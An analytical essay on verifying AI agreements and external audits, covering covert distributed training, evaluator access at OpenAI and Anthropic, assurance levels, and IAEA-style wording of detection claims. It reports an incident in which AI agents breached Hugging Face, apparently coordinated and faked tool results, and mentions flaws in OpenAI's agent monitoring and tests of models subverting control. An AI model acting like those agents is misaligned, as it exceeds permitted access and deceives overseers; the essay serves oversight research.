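MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the proposed agreement, built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to distributed runs larger than anyone has attempted. It proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the violator to use five times as many sites.

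MIRI expects the operation to need tens of thousands of sites. It gives three further reasons for thinking that someone would notice:

- Governments would locate and start tracking most existing AI chips when the agreement took effect, leaving few for a secret network.
- Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them could report it in return for protection and a reward.
- American or Chinese inspectors could visit a suspicious site and find evidence that led them to the others.

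Each of these reasons has a weakness. If 20,000 sites each held 16 H100-equivalents, they would hold 320,000 H100-equivalents in total, less than a third of the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for, so the initial count would have to be much more complete than today's public data. A technician who services a few small computer rooms may not recognise a violation, and so could not report it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand short-notice inspections that no country may refuse, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has ever used it.

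Having many sites makes it easier for the auditor to find one of them but may not help her uncover the network. Suppose there are 20,000 sites, each with an independent 0.1% chance of discovery. The auditor will find about 20 on average and almost certainly at least one. But if she treated each discovery as an isolated case, the violator would lose only about 0.1% of its chips and could continue. Her chance of uncovering the whole network depends on how often finding one site leads her to the rest. If 1% of discoveries do, her chance is 18%. If 10% do, it is 86%.

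MIRI gives no figure for either probability. It explains convincingly why a distributed operation would be expensive and risky, especially for a company or a small group, but its argument is less convincing for a state that controls its own technicians, their communications and inspectors' access. To help settle the matter, a government could run trials in which it sets up a few dozen small sites that exchange training-like traffic, tells inspectors about one of them, and records how many of the others the inspectors find.

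### When a violation needs less computing power

The curve over facility size has to be compared with the size of site a violation requires. At the earlier working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year. The table shows how many chips would be needed to complete a training run in one year.

| Size of the training run | H100 chips needed for a one-year run | Prospects of finding the site if nobody hides it |
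|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 80 | No distinctive outside signs |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 800 | Poor |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 7,900 | Near the limit of 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 79,000 | Mostly detectable |

A violator who trains for longer needs fewer chips, since a two-year run takes half as many as a one-year run of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would forbid training runs above a stated size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one, by Scher and colleagues, at 10²⁴. Satellites might therefore help enforce the two most permissive proposals but would contribute very little to the strictest, which has to rely on chip tracking and human sources.

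Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, and the requirement halves every year. A violator who needs 79,000 chips for a one-year run now would need about 9,900 after three years and fewer than 80 after ten. The one-year halving time is an illustration, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the real one.

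A regulator who keeps the threshold at 10²⁷ would then have an enforceable rule that no longer covers the danger. If she lowers the threshold to keep covering it, she has to find smaller sites, and her probability of detecting them with the same methods falls. A detection probability measured in one year can therefore become outdated even if violators don't change their behavior. More efficient chips and better methods of distributed training have a similar effect.

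An agreement could try to slow this down by restricting research on algorithms, but that research may be even harder to detect than a training run. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of these innovations using fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". They would also fall below the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the agreement he helped write.

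Small-scale research may not be enough, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full value only at scale. Researchers who wanted to confirm such ideas would need larger clusters, which are easier to detect. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands, so investigators could concentrate on them. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The scarcity of researchers would matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves, because people can copy and hide software far more easily than they can recruit experts.

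Controls on new chips can limit the problem. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a violator has only the chips it hid before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searchers would then need to find hidden capacity only once, at the start. But any chips they miss could later be enough for a violation, as the amount of computing required falls.

### The claim that a covert project would be too small

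*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips therefore "couldn't keep pace" with the open ones.

In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of which go to AI research and development. The open projects together would therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert one. If computing power largely determines the speed of progress, the covert project would advance much more slowly.

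The AI 2040 argument is about what a hidden project could achieve, not the chance of finding it, so it could be true even if nobody ever found the project. The difference matters because a relatively small project can still be a serious violation. At the working rate above, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, six times the most permissive of the proposed limits. A regulator who accepted the argument could reasonably worry less about such a project, but she could not report that no large undeclared training run had taken place.

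The argument also depends on two assumptions unrelated to detection. First, the hidden stock has to be about as small as the paper assumes. If 1% of 200 million H100-equivalents were outside the large data centres, that would be 2 million, four times the covert project's assumed share, although one project would be unlikely to control them all. Second, the covert project must not gain too much from the open projects' discoveries, a particular concern because the plan would require companies to publish nearly all their AI research. According to the paper, the plan limits this risk by relying more on computing power than on new algorithms for progress.

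The comparison is weakest when the agreement pauses the open projects, because even a much slower covert project could overtake them if they stop for several years. For this later period, the authors rely on detection instead. They expect that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors and ways to verify AI use without exposing private data, would make them very confident that no covert project existed. Without such technology they are less sure, but they still think a project of this size would very probably be detected. They have not tested that judgement, and they acknowledge substantial uncertainty about their model of covert projects. Today's lie detectors would add little, since Scher points out that polygraphs have not been scientifically established as reliable for screening people.

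How much a hidden site matters also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. Some participants in the debate over the plan would prefer to dismantle the industry that makes AI chips. In that case, a secret stock of 100,000 chips might give its owner a real advantage, though it would be negligible beside the huge open projects of Plan A. One supporter of dismantling the industry put the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%. That is a personal estimate, and even if it is correct, up to three in ten covert projects would go undetected.

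## Who did the checking and what they could see

Anyone who states a detection probability assumes that the checker could look where she needed to and report what she found. When outsiders check a frontier AI developer, the developer usually has some influence over what they can see and what they can report. Two evaluators who run equally good tests can therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

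### Payment, choice of tests and control of publication

An announcement that calls an evaluator "independent" may mean that the developer does not pay her, does not choose her tests, or cannot stop her from publishing. She can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for its assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It can therefore operate without developers' money, but it still needs their permission to study their unreleased models.

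Anthropic will pay for the evaluations it has commissioned from Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, should have no other significant business with that developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by writing a harsh report.

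A developer that chooses the tests can keep an evaluator away from its weak points without influencing the result of any test. If the tests have an 80% chance of detecting a violation in the areas they cover, but half of all violations happen outside those areas, the overall chance of detection is 40%. The same drop would occur for a monitor that reads only half the traffic.

Control of publication matters most when the developer can hide bad results. In the earlier example, with a 10% prior, an 80% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate, a clean result lowered the probability of a violation to 2.3%. That figure assumes the evaluator always publishes. If the developer instead hires three such evaluators with independent errors, and releases a single clean report whenever it receives at least one, that report lowers the probability only to 5.1%.

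A missing report can also be evidence of a violation. If readers know that a single evaluation took place and that the developer blocks every unfavourable report, the absence of a report raises the probability of a violation to 64%. Readers can't make this inference if they never heard about the evaluation, so a developer that announces each evaluation before it starts has less to gain from a veto.

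### What each kind of access can support

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product responded to particular requests on particular dates | What the model could do without safeguards, or what unreleased models do |
| Model without safeguards | The least the model can do with stated tools and a stated budget | How well the released product resists misuse |
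| Reasoning traces | That the model considered cheating or suspected a test, if it wrote this down | That it did neither, if it wrote nothing about them |
| Internal records | What happened in the activity that the records cover | What happened where the company kept or shared no records |
| Staff interviews | How staff understood an event, and where to look for evidence | That their account is true and complete |
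| Continuous presence | Whether the company followed its procedures during the stay, in the areas open to the evaluator | What happened before she arrived or in areas closed to her |

Evaluators often combine several kinds of evidence. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which ones they could not check themselves.

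Good access is less useful if the evaluator has little time to use it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers said they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they could use it. If a tester can complete 40 independent trials a day and finds no violations, her upper limit on the violation rate is about 2.5% after three days and about 0.36% after three weeks.

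### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company tells her and examines the whole organisation, whereas at lower levels she can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The table gives examples of what an auditor might say at each level.

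| Level | What the audit rests on | What the auditor might say | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information | "If the company's information is accurate, this system met the standard." | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a wider view of the company's risks | "Evidence we examined ourselves supports the company's main safety claims." | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
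| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | "We tested the company's claims throughout the organisation and relied on its word only where listed." | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | "The company did not deceive us about anything that would change our conclusion." | Not yet feasible |

Audits below AAL-4 do not rule out that the developer is lying. A customer who already trusts the developer may be satisfied with AAL-1, but a rival state would mainly want to know whether the developer had hidden something, and a clean AAL-1 audit would not settle that.

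Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can cause harm without ever being released, as the Hugging Face breach showed. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change, so they want findings to lapse when a key assumption no longer holds. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if developers adopted its proposals. But the proposals would also subject auditors to accreditation and outside review.

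### Reasonable assurance in financial audit

A financial auditor who approves a company's accounts gives "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to influence the people who rely on them. International auditing standards define this assurance as high but not absolute. Auditors test samples and depend partly on managers' explanations, and even a properly conducted audit can miss a fraud that managers have carefully concealed.

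The public often takes an approved set of accounts as a guarantee that nobody committed fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what an audit provides the "expectation gap", and it tends to cause public controversy when a company collapses soon after a favourable audit. Accountants also offer a cheaper service, called a review, which gives only "limited assurance": the accountant reports that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the accounts were wrong. This is close to "we found no violation", and most outside assessments of AI developers can support little more than that.

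AI auditors face a larger expectation gap than financial auditors do, because they have no agreed equivalent of a material misstatement and no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. An auditor working at AAL-4 would also promise more than a financial auditor, who does not claim to rule out deception.

An audit can still be worth something when the audited company pays for it, as companies do for their financial audits. In the United States, a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers.

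### METR's six days at OpenAI

The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a well-documented example of what outsiders can learn with good but limited access. Wijk and colleagues were a team of three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The questions concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Several other matters were out of scope:

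- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

The team initially had two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided a much broader set. The team based its final report on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

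To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test is useful because it doesn't rely on OpenAI's description of the data. But a sample of 100 can't give a very precise figure, since even if the team had traced all 100, the lower 95% confidence limit would be 97%.

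Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and they were not confident they would have noticed. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some records too subtly to detect. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, although all the fakes the team found were small, obvious tests.

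OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The team could say whether a removal was important to its conclusions, and it stated that none of the unmarked removals were. It also disclosed that, while drafting, its members worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

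Wijk and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence about what most of the agents did during the main week of the incident, but almost none about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

A second exercise that summer examined OpenAI's systems more deeply, but the public learned less from it. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the company's monitoring of its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, though they worked under escort. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards, but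 the evaluators have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

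Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The arrangement with METR, which began in October, comes closer to Amodei's promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted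 content.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic set the categories for redaction in advance and encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The team must not share what it learns, even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the third of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. A favourable SecureBio review would carry less weight than a favourable METR report based on the same evidence, because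 Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable review from SecureBio.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which gave four organisations much narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they may interview |
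| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms protect Apollo in some respects. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

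The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These limits matter most for violations that some employees know about and managers would prefer to keep quiet.

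Employees may also stay silent for fear of being fired. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, an assessor who hears of no problems from staff should consider whether those staff felt free to speak.

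OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) highlights a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

By the end of November, Anthropic had largely carried out its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun useful pilots that fell well short of employee-like access. thezvi also notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

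### The auditing provisions of the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is one of four layers of controls and audits that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author worked on binding national security agreements with companies, argues that nobody could ever show that a company had breached such wording. The one-page accord uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

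The signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. Outsiders can check whether they do, but hiring an auditor does not guarantee a thorough audit. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, and thezvi thinks this is plausible even though the same assessments fall short of Altman's pledge. A company's claim that it complies with the accord is therefore weak evidence about safety unless the company also publishes what the auditor was asked to examine, what access it had, and whether it has the right to publish.

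### How much embedded evaluators add

The main argument for embedded evaluators is that they can examine activity that outside tests never reach. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios. An evaluator who receives the finished model a week before release could not prevent that harm. Someone inside the company can follow training, read incident records and compare what staff do with what the company has promised.

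There is also some evidence that evaluators with privileged access find and report problems. The two researchers in the monitoring pilot found flaws within three weeks. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later, so evaluators do not always lose access after criticising a developer. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave other internal evidence out of the report, so readers had to take that decision on trust.

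Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because their access is voluntary. He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Wijk and colleagues' account of their own drafting shows that the pressure can affect even careful evaluators who take no money from the developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have access by law, and a bank cannot send them away after a bad report.

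These objections matter less for an unfavourable finding, which is convincing even from a dependent evaluator because she had reasons to soften it. A favourable finding deserves less weight when the developer chose the scope, set a short deadline or could block publication. Of the current arrangements, METR's at Anthropic gives the evaluator the strongest position on publication, although Anthropic still decides whether the team stays.

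Better access raises the chance of finding a violation by an unknown amount. A developer could measure this with planted cases, as it can for a monitor. For example, a few employees could stage harmless breaches of the developer's safety rules, and the board could count how many the embedded team finds within three months. If the team found 8 out of 10, the estimated detection probability would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. Readers would learn more from this estimate, even with its wide interval, than from the word "independent".

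## How to word a public claim about detection

An auditor who writes "we are confident that no prohibited training run took place" may mean that such a run is very improbable, or that she has strong evidence for her conclusion. The first meaning concerns likelihood, which is how probable an event is, and the second concerns confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are.

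Two auditors could each put the probability of a prohibited run at 2%, and call themselves confident, on very different evidence. The first has inspected nothing and relies on the developer's good record. The second has tested her checks on planted violations, then applied them at every declared site and found no violations. One unexplained electricity bill could easily change the first auditor's mind, but it would be less likely to change the second's because she already has evidence about what the chips were doing.

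### Scales for likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. The directive gives analysts seven bands of probability, each with fixed terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a similar scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

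| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A check with an 85% chance of detecting a violation is "very likely" to catch it on the intelligence scale but only "likely" to on the IPCC scale. An auditor who uses these terms should therefore give the number too. The IPCC guidance recommends a probability range over the terms when there is enough information to give one. The intelligence scale also goes no lower than 1%, so it has no term for the much smaller rates that matter when people use a model millions of times.

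IPCC authors rate confidence by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high), then combining the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these levels are not probabilities and differ from statistical confidence. AI evaluators need the same warning because they often report 95% confidence limits. A reader should have low confidence in such a limit if the model recognised the test.

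ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule has not ended the confusion, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) that was finished in 2019. The paper found that agencies defined confidence differently and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It also argued that confidence and likelihood are hard to separate because the same facts support both. For example, it makes little sense to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement.

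The IPCC partly avoids this problem by expecting high confidence before authors state how likely an event is. Otherwise they describe the evidence. An AI auditor could follow the same practice. If she has never measured her detection probability, she can report what she examined and what she found, without choosing a percentage. If she has measured it, she can use two sentences:

> We put the probability of a prohibited run at the declared sites at about 2%. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because we tested our checks on planted violations but not on disguised ones.

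How an auditor frames a number matters too. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures. An auditor can likewise say that her check catches 95% of violations and misses 5%.

### How nuclear inspectors word their findings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In its annual statement, it reports what inspectors found before it gives a conclusion. In the statement for 2023, the IAEA (2024) reported three findings for 74 states:

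- no indication that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful activities;
- no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared facilities;
- no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The IAEA concluded "on this basis" that all nuclear material in those states remained in peaceful activities, a finding known as the broader conclusion. It claims less about other states. The table gives the IAEA's reported results for 2024.

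| Number of states | Inspectors' position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Full safeguards agreement and additional protocol, with all evaluations complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 61 | The same agreements, but unfinished evaluations of possible undeclared activity | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 31 | Full agreement but no additional protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
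| 8 | Narrower agreements, including those of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Only the items or selected facilities under safeguards |
| 15 | Outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | None |

The additional protocol gives inspectors access to more information and more places. Without it, the IAEA does not draw a conclusion about undeclared activity, even when it has no reason to suspect any. The 92 states in the second and third rows therefore received a narrower statement, which does not accuse them of anything.

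The broader conclusion still goes further than "we found no indication". The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the agency must first evaluate all the relevant information it has about a state and deal with any anomalies or inconsistencies. Neither type of conclusion states a detection probability, so readers cannot calculate how likely inspectors are to have missed something. AI auditors could separate findings from conclusions, as the IAEA does, and also state the detection probability.

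The IAEA learned to make this distinction from Iraq. Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material and installations that a state had declared. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted these inspections, yet it hid a weapons programme for a decade. Baute (2004) recalls in *Timeline IRAQ* that most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community for assuming that a state would keep such a promise.

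Even if the inspectors' findings about declared material were accurate, they could have given false reassurance about Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed between 1991 and 1993 that inspectors must verify both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has nothing else to declare. In 1997 the agency adopted the additional protocol to help inspectors check completeness. A compute auditor has the same two tasks and, as Tuwaitha showed, undeclared work can take place at a site she already visits.

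A body that cannot draw a conclusion also has to explain why. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gave the last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium as 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. The report said the agency could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. It noted one recent inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and attributed the gap elsewhere to a lack of access and information.

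This wording dates the old number, separates the verified amount from the estimate, and does not present a lack of information as a sign that nothing is wrong. It also does not claim that Iran has moved the uranium. The IAEA may be unable to reach a conclusion for quite different reasons. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine either, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

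The wording of claims about Iraq mattered again before the 2003 war. On 7 March that year, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that they needed more time to complete their investigation. A US intelligence estimate of October 2002 had used confidence levels without explaining them. The National Intelligence University paper calls that estimate flawed, and the search for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion was fruitless. The IAEA's statement made clear to the Security Council which work was unfinished, though one case cannot show that careful wording leads to better judgement.

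### How much uncertainty to accept

Inspectors can estimate how likely they are to miss a violation, but they cannot determine how much risk a government should take. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. War on the Rocks recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven.

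Suppose that 100 tremors a year are ambiguous and 10 of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have a 53% chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances are 3% and 7%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and the threat of an inspection might deter some tests, but neither three nor seven inspections would have made detection certain.

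Scientists could have calculated such probabilities, but they could not have derived three or seven from them, because each government also had to weigh the danger of missing a test against the secrets inspectors might learn. War on the Rocks therefore describes both numbers as political judgements. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

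An AI auditor should avoid calling her detection probability "sufficient" unless someone with the authority to decide has set a standard. She can report the figure, such as 80%, and let the regulator or the treaty's members decide whether it is enough, which may depend on what they would do with the result. A government might accept a 40% miss rate in an agreement that only gives early warning of large training runs, but reject it in an agreement that requires the government to stop its own large runs.

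The probability of detection also affects whether rivals hold back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the first stage, each state chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In the second, which repeats until AGI arrives, each state complies, races openly or cheats in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

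In this model, fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating even without inspectors, because the cheating state would suffer too. But it does not deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first. Preventing that kind of cheating requires detecting and punishing it. Detection becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI seems closer, because less time remains for punishment.

A claim that gives the detection probability but not the detection delay leaves out something a rival needs to know. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 10 units by cheating, that punishment takes away 2 units a month until AGI arrives, and that the detection probability is 80%. If detection is immediate, the expected punishment is 38.4 units with 24 months left, which exceeds the gain, but 9.6 units with 6 months left, which is slightly less than the gain. If the auditor takes three months to notice a violation, the state starts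 to benefit from cheating about nine months before AGI instead of six.

The RAND model also shows why a state might want to publish more than its own law requires. A government that cannot see what its own AI industry is doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. Partly for this reason, RAND recommends compute registries, licences, audits and incident reports. The model's results depend on assumptions about how states value AGI, catastrophe and secrecy, so they are better evidence of which factors matter than of how a particular rival would behave.

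### Claims in system cards

Developers make many of their public claims in the system cards they release with new models. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines how a test result becomes a public statement. He asks what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, whether its safeguards were on, what threshold it applied and what uncertainty remained. He argues that readers need to be able to trace these steps, because otherwise the report serves more to reassure them than to provide evidence.

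Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 meets several of these demands in its section on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads for a user. The section reports how often attacks succeeded in coding, computer use and web browsing, broken down by number of attempts. It gives results with and without safeguards, so readers can see how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the surrounding system. If Anthropic later switched off a safeguard, the claim about the protected system would no longer apply.

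A public claim about detection should also state how the attackers chose their attacks. Samadi cites Google DeepMind research which found that attacks could give false confidence in a defence if nobody had adapted them to it. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks supports a claim about those attacks, but only weakly supports a claim about attackers who keep changing their approach.

The same card makes a different kind of claim about biological weapons. After a series of tests, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, determined that "ASL-3" safeguards were appropriate. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and higher levels require stronger protections.) The tests informed this decision, but the officer still had to judge which protections fit the evidence, so the claim does not mean the tests showed that the model cannot help an attacker. OpenAI's Preparedness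 Framework also relies on judgement, because it lets internal advisers weigh all the available evidence when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

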